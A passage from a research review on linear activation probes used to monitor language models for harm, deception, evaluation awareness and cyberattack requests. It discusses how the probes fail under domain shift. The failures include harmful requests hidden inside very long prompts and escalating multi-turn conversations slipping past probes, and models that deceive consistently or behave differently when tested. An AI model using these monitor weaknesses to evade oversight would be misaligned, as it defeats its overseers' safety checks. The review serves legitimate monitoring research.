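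However, the calculation undercounts the possible probes. The probe has 4,097 weights, counting the bias, and each can take any of 2³² values, so there are (2³²)^4,097 possible probes. Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 4,097 instead. With the correct count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples, so the 40,000 is a rule of thumb and not a guarantee. It has some empirical support, since the sizes they recommended always gave a power above 0.8 in their case studies. They also advise against collecting more data when a pilot shows only a very small gap between two set-ups, such as half a point, because the set-ups may not really differ.

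### Coverage of the kinds of case

Bounds of this type allow for the worst case, and in practice probes often learn from far fewer examples. Checkervarty measured how quickly probes improve for three properties that a company might monitor: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote labelled conversations for each property. Checkervarty then trained probes on 10 to 590 of them at a time, mainly using the activations of Gemma-3-27B, and fitted a curve to the scores:

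A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after n training examples, L is its starting level, U is the level it approaches, and k sets the steepness of the curve. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its total gain, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harm probes and 164 for the instruction probes. When the prompts to the generating models described the kinds of conversation in the test data, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.055 for the high-stakes and harm probes and by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

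To test whether following an instruction is a subtler property than the other two, Checkervarty divided the data into kinds of case. For example, one kind of failure to follow an instruction is refusing a harmless request, and another is repeating an earlier answer after the user has supplied a new document. When all the training examples were of the kind being tested, the median half-gain size was about 11 generated examples for instruction following and 7 for the other two properties, so a single kind of case is about equally quick to learn for all three.

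Examples of one kind help with other kinds more for some properties than for others. When Checkervarty removed a kind's own examples from the training set, the remaining examples still produced 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only two thirds for instruction following. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two properties, or 66% when real conversations replace generated ones. Three properties are too few to establish how common either pattern is.

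Checkervarty turns the finding into a planning rule. The investigator lists the K kinds of case that a property covers, generates examples of each, and measures T, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The number of examples needed for one kind is then multiplied by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds cover one another completely, T and R are both 1. If they don't cover one another at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the rule gives a multiplier of 3, but the measured one was about 5. On generated data, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for eight of thirteen test sets, so it gives only a rough estimate. It also applies only to kinds of case the investigator has thought to list.

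In this study, Checkervarty trained the probes on small labelled sets but used much larger ones to decide when to stop training and to score the finished probes.

| Property | Median half-gain size | Median half-gain size, one kind alone | Labelled examples for deciding when to stop | Labelled test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 7 | 1,908 | 4,408 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 7 | 290 | 866 |
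| Instruction followed | 164 | 11 | 404 | 1,188 |

Language models labelled these sets too, although people checked 30–40% of the samples for harm and instruction following. A high-stakes probe trained on 80 generated conversations therefore depended on another 6,316 labelled ones.

### Probes trained on a handful of positives

Some probes have needed even fewer training examples. Checkervarty cites earlier work in which a probe trained on a single pair of contrasting texts detected a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Checkervarty also cites a study in which truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. That study combined several datasets, however, and adding more of them kept improving the probe, so the training data still had to be varied even though a few examples of each kind were enough.

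Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a case that matters for safety, in which a company has thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a few confirmed examples of misbehaviour. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positives, using either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Plentiful examples of normal behaviour can therefore partly make up for a shortage of positives.

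A probe that can be trained on a few labelled positives still needs more of them for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim scored their probes on test sets in which half the examples were labelled positives. A company with three confirmed cases of deception could train such a probe but could not measure how many other cases it would catch. Their averages cover only the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, and the main experiments had no separate validation set for choosing them. An investigator with a handful of positives would have had trouble identifying those designs. Tyagi and Heimersheim also warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment.

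### Language models as writers and annotators

Another way to save labour is to have a language model write examples for chosen labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the passage's sentence structure to keep the structure from revealing the label. GPT-4o then labelled every text again using a different prompt, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels.

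Filtering out pairs with matching labels can remove many errors. Suppose every pair contains one positive and one negative example, and the labelling model is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. It gets both labels right in 81% of pairs and both wrong in 1%, and the filter discards the other 18%. About one in 82 of the remaining pairs would then have the wrong labels. But mistakes are not independent if the model applies the concept wrongly, because it will repeat the same mistake. Using several models may not help either. Henry's pairs had passed a test of agreement between models, and human reviewers still rejected a third of those they saw.

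Someone therefore still has to pay for human labels to check the automatic ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised the prompt until the labeller exceeded 90% accuracy on at least 360 texts hand-labelled by students. They say they don't know how much error the students' labels introduced. With 360 texts, the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. It is probably also a little too high if they measured it on the same texts they used to revise the prompt.

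Word choice in generated texts can also reveal their labels. A probe on the average of the model's input word vectors, before any layer had processed them, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the best probes on later layers. Ambitious people may use different words, or GPT-4o may have a stock way of writing about them, and finding out which would take more checking. Even accurately labelled synthetic texts may not resemble the conversations a deployed probe will be used on.

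Generating examples also has diminishing returns. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write extra spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. For their best probes, doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. When they expanded the set ten or twenty times, performance fell, and they found that some of the generated emails were nearly identical. They expect the problem to be worse for misbehaviour at the edge of the generating model's abilities, since the model might struggle to write varied examples.

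*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that builds probes on demand. For any concept someone names, it writes 25 pairs of sentences, where the two sentences in each pair differ only in the part that expresses the concept. It then computes a direction from the pairs and scores an activation along it. A new probe therefore takes very little human work, but the labels are only as good as the agent's grasp of the concept, and errors like those in Henry's pairs would affect the direction unless someone read the sentences.

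### Difference of means still needs sorted examples

Another possible saving is a method that some researchers describe as unsupervised, meaning that it uses no labels. Henry applies that word to difference of means and contrasts it with supervised probes, which require labelled data. *MAxBench* (2026) gives the formula for difference of means as

d = (mean activation of examples labelled 1) − (mean activation of examples labelled 0)

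An investigator can't compute either mean without first sorting the examples into positives and negatives. Suppose two positives have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two negatives have (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The means are (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the direction is their difference, (2, 1). If someone swaps the labels of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) without changing any activations, the means become (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the direction becomes (0, 1). Henry's directions come from the 250 sorted pairs per concept, and *From Stories to Features* classifies the method as supervised.

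The method does not require fitting weights step by step, and when a model writes each text to order, nobody has to annotate it afterwards. But someone still has to define the concept and check the pairs.

Difference of means can also make poorer use of the same labels. Henry compared it with logistic regression, a linear probe fitted by cross-entropy, on 102 combinations of model and concept, giving both methods the same 400 labelled training texts. Mean AUROC was 0.965 for difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of the gap came from the 22 combinations where difference of means scored below 0.95, on which logistic regression did better by an average of 0.119. Henry concludes that, where labels are unavailable, difference of means recovers about 97% of what a supervised probe achieves, but the comparison doesn't test that setting because both methods used labels.

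To test the stability of difference-of-means directions, Henry split each concept's pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.97 on seven models but 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B. Extrapolating from a fitted curve, Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions. A probe trained on half of the pairs still classified the other half well, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999, so the activations contained the information even though the difference of means gave an unstable direction.

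### States that nobody can label

More annotation doesn't help when nobody can observe the right answer. Annotators can see whether a sentence is in the past tense, but not whether a model believes something or intends to deceive. They therefore label what they can observe, usually the text or the instruction that the model received.

Abdelwahab and colleagues want their probes to show what a model is "thinking" about, but they label each activation according to the text that produced it, so a positive label for ambition means that the text expresses ambition. They argue against using a language model as the monitor, partly because it would infer the other model's thoughts from its words, which fails if that model is trying to mislead. Yet their own labels came from a language model reading the texts. A probe trained on these labels may still detect something about the model's internal state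 if that state normally matches the text. But the labels include no cases where the two differ, so they can't be used to tell which one the probe detects.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises the same difficulty. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes the difference between mean activations in testing contexts and in deployment contexts. In one training pair, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the answer is yes in the positive text and no in the negative text. The label records which answer appears in the text, but the model might hold the same belief in both cases. The researchers compared their probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons help to rule out some trivial explanations but don't supply labels for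 what the model believes. Another 100,000 prompts would give a more precise estimate of how well the probe recognises testing contexts, but the model's belief would still be unknown.

The honesty data that Tyagi and Heimersheim used comes closer to labelling an internal state. In the benchmark, called MASK, the model first answers a factual question phrased in several neutral ways, to establish what it believes. It then answers under pressure to say something different, for example after being told that the user's boss insists on a wrong date. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, which makes it more likely that a false answer under pressure was dishonest and not just mistaken. But the method relies on the model's neutral answers as evidence of its beliefs. It would therefore mislabel a model that gave the same false answer every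 time, and a safety monitor would most need to catch that kind of consistent deception.

Researchers who do without such labels still face the problem when they check their results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Anthropic to describe Claude's activations in plain language. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot compare these descriptions with the truth, because a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They instead checked indirectly, and found that the descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Both results would be expected if the method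 detects suspicion, but also if it only detects artificial-looking text.

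## Domain shift and the property a probe really learns

If a probe trained to detect evaluation awareness detects artificial-looking text instead, it has learned a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the intended property in the data. A probe learns whatever predicts its training labels, and the same feature also predicts the labels of test examples from the same source. The error appears under domain shift, when the probe is applied to data that differ from its training data.

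### Cues that agree with the label

Suppose the word "urgent" appears in 95% of the training texts that have some property and in 5% of those that lack it. A probe that detects only this word scores 95% on the training data and about 95% on held-out texts from the same source. It scores 50% on a balanced set of new texts where the word is equally common in both classes, and 5% on a set where the original pattern is reversed. A second probe that detects the property itself but misclassifies 7% of texts would score 93% on all of these sets. An investigator who compared the two probes on held-out texts from the original source would choose the word detector, and testing on more texts from that source would increase their confidence in the wrong probe.

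In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tried to keep their sycophancy probes from relying on such a cue. Sycophancy in their data means agreeing with a professor's false claim. If every honest reply had contradicted the professor, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting agreement. They therefore included cases where the professor was right, which made 29% of the honest replies agreements too. A probe that detected only agreement would then classify all the sycophantic replies correctly but only 71% of the honest ones, for an accuracy of 85.5% on balanced data. That could still look like success, and Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on tests with other kinds of data.

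Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other cues even when the property has a clear signal of its own. They assume that part of the activation depends on the property and separates the two classes perfectly, while the rest depends on something else. They also assume that fitting finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from its nearest training example. Fitting by cross-entropy approaches this boundary on separable data if it runs long enough.

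Even when one number in the activation predicts a property perfectly, a probe may also rely on others. Suppose examples with the property have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and examples without it have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number always matches the label, while the sign of the second matches it only half the time. A probe that uses only the first number has a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) has the widest possible margin, √2 (about 1.41), so fitting for the widest margin produces this probe. It gives a new example with the property and activation (1, −2) a score of −1, which is wrong, although the first number alone would have given the right answer.

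The probe gives the second number weight because it agrees with the label on the two examples closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires a correlation only among such borderline examples, so a correlate that looks weak across the whole dataset can still influence the probe. But the result depends on the fitting method. In this example, difference of means gives the direction (4, 0), which ignores the second number, though the method would pick up a cue that agreed with the label on average.

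The proof also explains why amnesic probing can remove features correlated with the property along with the property itself. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the removal destroyed more of the features a network needed for its main task as the correlation grew, until the network performed no better than chance.

### Comparing probes with the words alone

A text-only classifier, which served as a baseline for the tense probe, is also an easy way to check for surface cues. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares such classifiers with several published probes. Two of the probes predicted a chatbot user's age group from the chatbot's activations with 98% and 96% accuracy, while a classifier that used only patterns of words and letters in the same conversations scored 98%. The probes may still detect the model's impression of the user, but their accuracy isn't evidence that they do, because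 the text alone is enough to predict the age group.

Language models wrote those conversations by playing users of different ages and genders, so some cues might be specific to the model that wrote them. Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy was 88% for age and 76% for gender, compared with 98% and 95% on GPT-3.5's own conversations. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 77% for gender, so those conversations seem to reveal less about gender. That probably explains most of the drop in gender accuracy, rather than a cue that stopped working.

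A lower score after a shift can therefore mean that the new data hold less information. Garg confirmed this in a controlled statistical task where the best possible score can be calculated. Under a shift, the share of variation that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the maximum share explainable from the input fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The best possible score is unknown for real text, but a probe trained on the new data gives a useful reference point.

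### Truth probes and negation

Truth has been the main test case for these worries. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language models' activations to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the classifiers might detect a property that only correlates with truth in the training data.

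A probe could separate the true sentence "The city of Paris is in France" from the false sentence "The city of Paris is in Australia" by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses their truth but leaves the city and the country the same, so the probe would get every negated statement wrong.

Marks and Tegmark reported directions in Llama-2 models that separate true from false statements and carry over to other topics. Garg set some of their published accuracies beside those of text classifiers trained on the same statements:

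| Training statements | Test statements | Text alone | Probe on 13B model | Probe on 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons with "larger" and with "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| City locations, plain only | Negated city locations | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Number comparisons with "larger" only | Number comparisons with "smaller" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

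The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect more than wording, since numbers and cities have little to do with Spanish vocabulary. In both rows, the training data contained opposite kinds of statement. When the training data contained only one kind, the probes did far worse, even though the test statements were on the same topic. A probe trained only on "larger" statements can succeed by detecting whether the first number is bigger, but this gives the wrong answer for every "smaller" statement. Model size had no consistent effect, since the larger model's probe did better on the number comparisons and worse on the negated cities.

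Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failures in 2024 by proposing that truth occupies two directions in the activations. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h ≈ m + t g + t s p

where m is an average activation, g is a general truth direction, and p is a direction whose relation to truth flips under negation. For plain statements s is always 1, so g and p appear only as the sum g + p, and no amount of such data can separate them. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements uses that sum as its direction. Its scores for a true and a false negated statement differ by

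2(g − p) · (g + p) = 2(|g|² − |p|²)

The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than p and in reverse order if p is longer. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels p and leaves g, which fits the second row of the table.

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, p accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and g for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers g accounted for more than p. Correspondingly, probes trained on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with AUROCs near 0, whereas those from the middle layers generalised well. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards, so the usual test score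 did not reveal the problem.

Even at a later layer, the direction is not universal. At layer 25, probes trained on single city statements also worked on statements that joined two of them with "and", but much less well on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. The truth of the longer statements could therefore be decoded fairly well, but not with the probe trained on shorter ones. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

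Instructions in the prompt also affect probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple factual statements became almost perpendicular to those found without it. But the question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple factual statements without instructions, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with them. The model may compute truth in a common form only when it is prompted to judge truth.

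*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers a more hopeful reading, with preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models but not in weaker ones. It also cautions that "truth" is an idealised concept and may not be what the probes measure. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a probe could, for example, detect what people commonly assert.

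The evidence for a shared direction is weaker for the correctness of a model's own answers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes trained on different tasks and finds that most pairs have a cosine similarity below 0.5, or an angle of more than 60 degrees. "Orthogonal" is somewhat strong, since even a similarity of 0.4 is far above what two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper treats the angle as the cause of the poor transfer, but with a correlation of that size, other causes may also contribute.

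Together, these studies suggest that a probe can learn a direction that separates true from false short factual statements in the middle and later layers of some models, if its training data include negations. They do not show that the probe would work as a general lie detector. Applying a truth probe to long arguments, calculations or a model's own answers requires evidence from that kind of text.

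### New tasks and new sources

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them at increasing distances from their training data. With the amount of training data held constant, they trained probes on data from the same dataset as the test, on several other datasets, on one other dataset for the same task, or on one or more datasets for a different task, such as summarising instead of answering questions. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises after discarding those it ranks least reliable, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

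On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on the dataset it was trained on and between 0.26 and 0.46 in the other settings. On long answers, it fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. An untrained method, which uses the probability the model gave to its own words, scored 0.57 on the short answers. Only one of the eleven trained methods beat it on new data, in one setting, by 0.02. On long answers, the untrained method was useless, scoring −0.01.

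The information can still be present despite the loss. Stacey and colleagues trained and tested a separate linear probe on each dataset and found that the probes could still do well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed from one dataset to another. Suppose that on one dataset correct answers have the activation (1, 0) and wrong ones (−1, 0), while on another correct answers have (0, 1) and wrong ones (0, −1). Correctness is perfectly decodable in both datasets, but a probe with weights (1, 0), fitted to the first, gives every answer in the second a score of 0.

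Test scores on the original dataset also failed to predict which probes would still work when trained on data from a different task. The simple probe and a more elaborate one, based on the model's attention patterns, both scored 0.63 on the original dataset. After training on one dataset from a different task, the simple probe scored 0.32 and the elaborate one 0.08. Moving the simple probe from the middle layer to the top layer lowered its score by 0.09 on the original dataset, but by 0.49 when it was trained on several datasets from a different task.

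Part of the measured loss depends on how the answers are graded. Stacey and colleagues mainly used an automatic score of factual consistency. By that score, the simple probe kept 56% of its performance on short answers after training on several datasets for a different task. When a language model graded the same answers for the evaluation, the probe kept 71%. Some of the apparent failure may therefore come from grading errors that vary between tasks.

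Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, ran a similar test on language proficiency. They trained probes on seven models to grade 6,049 texts by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. They first tested the probes on held-out texts from the same nine collections, then left one collection out of training and tested on it. Average agreement with the official grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 in the first test to 0.379 in the second. They report this as a drop of 37.9%, but their averages give 35.4%.

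A probe could narrow down a text's grade by recognising its language or essay topic, because the grades were distributed differently across the collections. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at the second or third of the five grades, while only one of the 488 texts in the English collection ICLE500 was below the third. This shortcut would help on test texts from the same collections but could mislead the probe on a new collection.

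Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. A baseline using only the lengths of texts, sentences and words also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34 (calculated by subtracting the probes' reported advantage from their averages). The new collections may have been harder to grade. Grading procedures also differed. Some collections used the average of three raters, for example, and another used the level of the course a student attended. Even a perfect detector of proficiency could not match graders who disagree about what the levels mean. Still, the probes' advantage over the length baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, which suggests that much of what they had added was specific to the original collections.

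Careful design of the training data can make shortcuts less useful. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three things about a request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. For half of their training data, they wrote eight requests about each scenario, one for every combination of labels, so that the probes could not infer the labels from the topic. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.02% of 920 test requests.

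A follow-up test used 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already states the number it asks for. Probes on four models beat the best text-based classifier on these requests by 19.55 to 23.64 points, so the probes detect more than the wording. But the requests were designed to fool anything that relies on wording, so beating a text classifier doesn't show that a probe is reliable on them.

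### Directions that depend on the prompt

The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can determine what an investigator concludes about a model. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined the difference-of-means directions that researchers use to study evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then wrapped them around identical tasks. Pairing each test prompt with each ordinary-use prompt gave 36 directions per model, all meant to capture the same concept.

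Noël measured how well each direction separated 400 other texts, labelled as testing or deployment, in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and correlated the scores with model size. Changing only the wording for ordinary use, while keeping the same test announcement, moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models score higher, and both results fell within the range of these correlations.

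Four models are few for a correlation, but the wordings had consistent effects. When Noël split the test texts in half, each wording produced much the same trend in both halves. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. The directions also varied with the wording. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

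Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. This may be partly because the four models were so alike, since their scores differed by only 0.023 after averaging over prompts. More prompts would make the comparison more reliable, because the models' ranking changed with the wording and more test texts could not average that out. Noël estimates that a comparison based on one pair of prompts has a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test texts would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

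The test texts are also confounded, because those labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real requests from users. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still achieved a substantial fraction of the published scores. These results show that a score from a single pair of prompts is a poor basis for comparing models, though they do not show that models fail to represent being tested.

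### Long prompts and long conversations in Gemini

The most detailed evidence from a commercial system concerns probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained them on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They left long prompts out of the training data because of the cost. For testing, they placed harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. Harmless long prompts built similarly averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

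| Detector | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
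| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 6 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2.5, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same request appears in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

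An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the important ones. If each of the 50 tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would make up 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 5% in the long one. The activations may mark the request just as clearly in both prompts, so the failure can come entirely from how the probe combines them.

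Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a million harmless tokens offer many chances for an accidental high score. One probe built this way missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82.14% of harmless ones. The sliding-window probe is a compromise that averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Without training on long prompts, it performed almost as well as the attention probe that had been trained on them. Including long prompts had multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

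The failure on conversations was different because the training data did include them. In these examples, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The sliding-window probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short prompts. One linear probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Including the relevant kind of case in training helped a lot in Checkervarty's experiments, but it did not solve the problem here.

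Kramár and colleagues chose each alarm threshold on a validation set of short prompts only. Some of the losses may therefore come from a threshold that didn't suit the new setting, even where the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A company could correct that cheaply with labelled examples from the new setting. The prompted language model was more robust than the simpler probes on long prompts and conversations, but Kramár and colleagues recommend using it only where a probe is uncertain. This combination can miss fewer harmful requests than the language model alone while using it in less than 10% of cases, although the error bars are wide.

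### When almost every message is harmless

Moving a probe from a test set to live traffic also changes how common the property is. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0089

or less than 1%. Among a million messages, 100 are dangerous and the probe catches 90 of them, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right. Neither the probe nor its error rates have changed, and its AUROC would be the same in both settings if the messages within each class were similar.

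For half the alarms to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of harmless messages. Checking that rate takes a lot of data, because a sample of 100,000 harmless messages would produce only about nine false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful prompt, because harmful prompts are so rare.

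An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In this example, a flagged message is 89 times as likely to be dangerous as a message picked at random, and a second check has to cover only about 1% of the traffic. If that check also caught 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, 81 dangerous messages and about 100 harmless ones would remain, so nearly 45% of the final alarms would be right. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a harmless message full of alarming words could trigger both checks.

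### Probes that carried over

Some probes have kept working after a shift without retraining. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by filler, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. They used a probe to predict the right action from the activations, and treated any disagreement with the model's answer as a warning of an error. On 16 models, this warning detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 AUROC.

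Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference. The probes kept their advantage over the model's confidence on all six models under each of the three shifts, by an average of 0.100. With two shifts at once, they kept it on five of the six. This may be partly because the researchers had paired the words at random in every trial, so no noun could serve as a cue to the right action. However, the task is artificial and requires a single-token answer. The probes' own accuracy may also have fallen, since they could still have kept their advantage if the model's confidence became less informative too.

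A change of model is another kind of shift. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a distilled model that had been further trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the original prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

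If the rotation had been the only change, a probe would have kept a fraction of the class separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. For the distilled models that fraction was 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes actually kept 0.88 to 0.98. A developer who updates a model in one of these ways may therefore not need to retrain its probes. However, earlier work on sleeper agents, which Tsatsos cites, found that probe directions did not carry over between models with different bases.

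Tsatsos had chosen training prompts that make alarming words a poor cue, such as a question about killing a Python process paired with one about killing a person. On those prompts, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were not. If such requests made up 1% of traffic and one message in 10,000 was dangerous, these requests alone would cause at least 29 false alarms for every dangerous message. The probes transferred to the new models but kept their tendency to react to the appearance of harm.

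## What a failed probe does and does not show

A probe can also score badly on data of the same kind as its training data. If it does no better than a baseline, researchers call this a null result. A null result is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that were in a model's training data, states the usual view that a null result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place in the network where the researchers took the activations. Even that is slightly too strong, because a probe trained on too few examples can miss a linear signal.

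### Other explanations for a low score

A probe can miss information that is present for several reasons:

- The probe may be too simple for the form in which the activations hold the property.
- The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token. In models trained on the board game Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board generally becomes easier to read linearly in deeper layers. McKenzie and colleagues' probes did badly when they used only the last token.
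- There may be too few training examples. This is probably why Pimentel and colleagues' probes extracted less about Turkish parts of speech from BERT than from fastText.
- The network may store the property in terms that differ from the researcher's labels.

A researcher can fairly easily check whether a probe failed because it used the wrong layer, the wrong token or too little data. For example, they can train a probe at every layer, and can compare the scores from half the data and all of it to see whether the score is still rising. It is harder to rule out that the probe is too simple or that the labels use the wrong terms, and sometimes these are the same problem.

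### The exclusive-or case

The exclusive or of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, it is true for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and false for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). When all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone gives any information about the answer, but the two together determine it.

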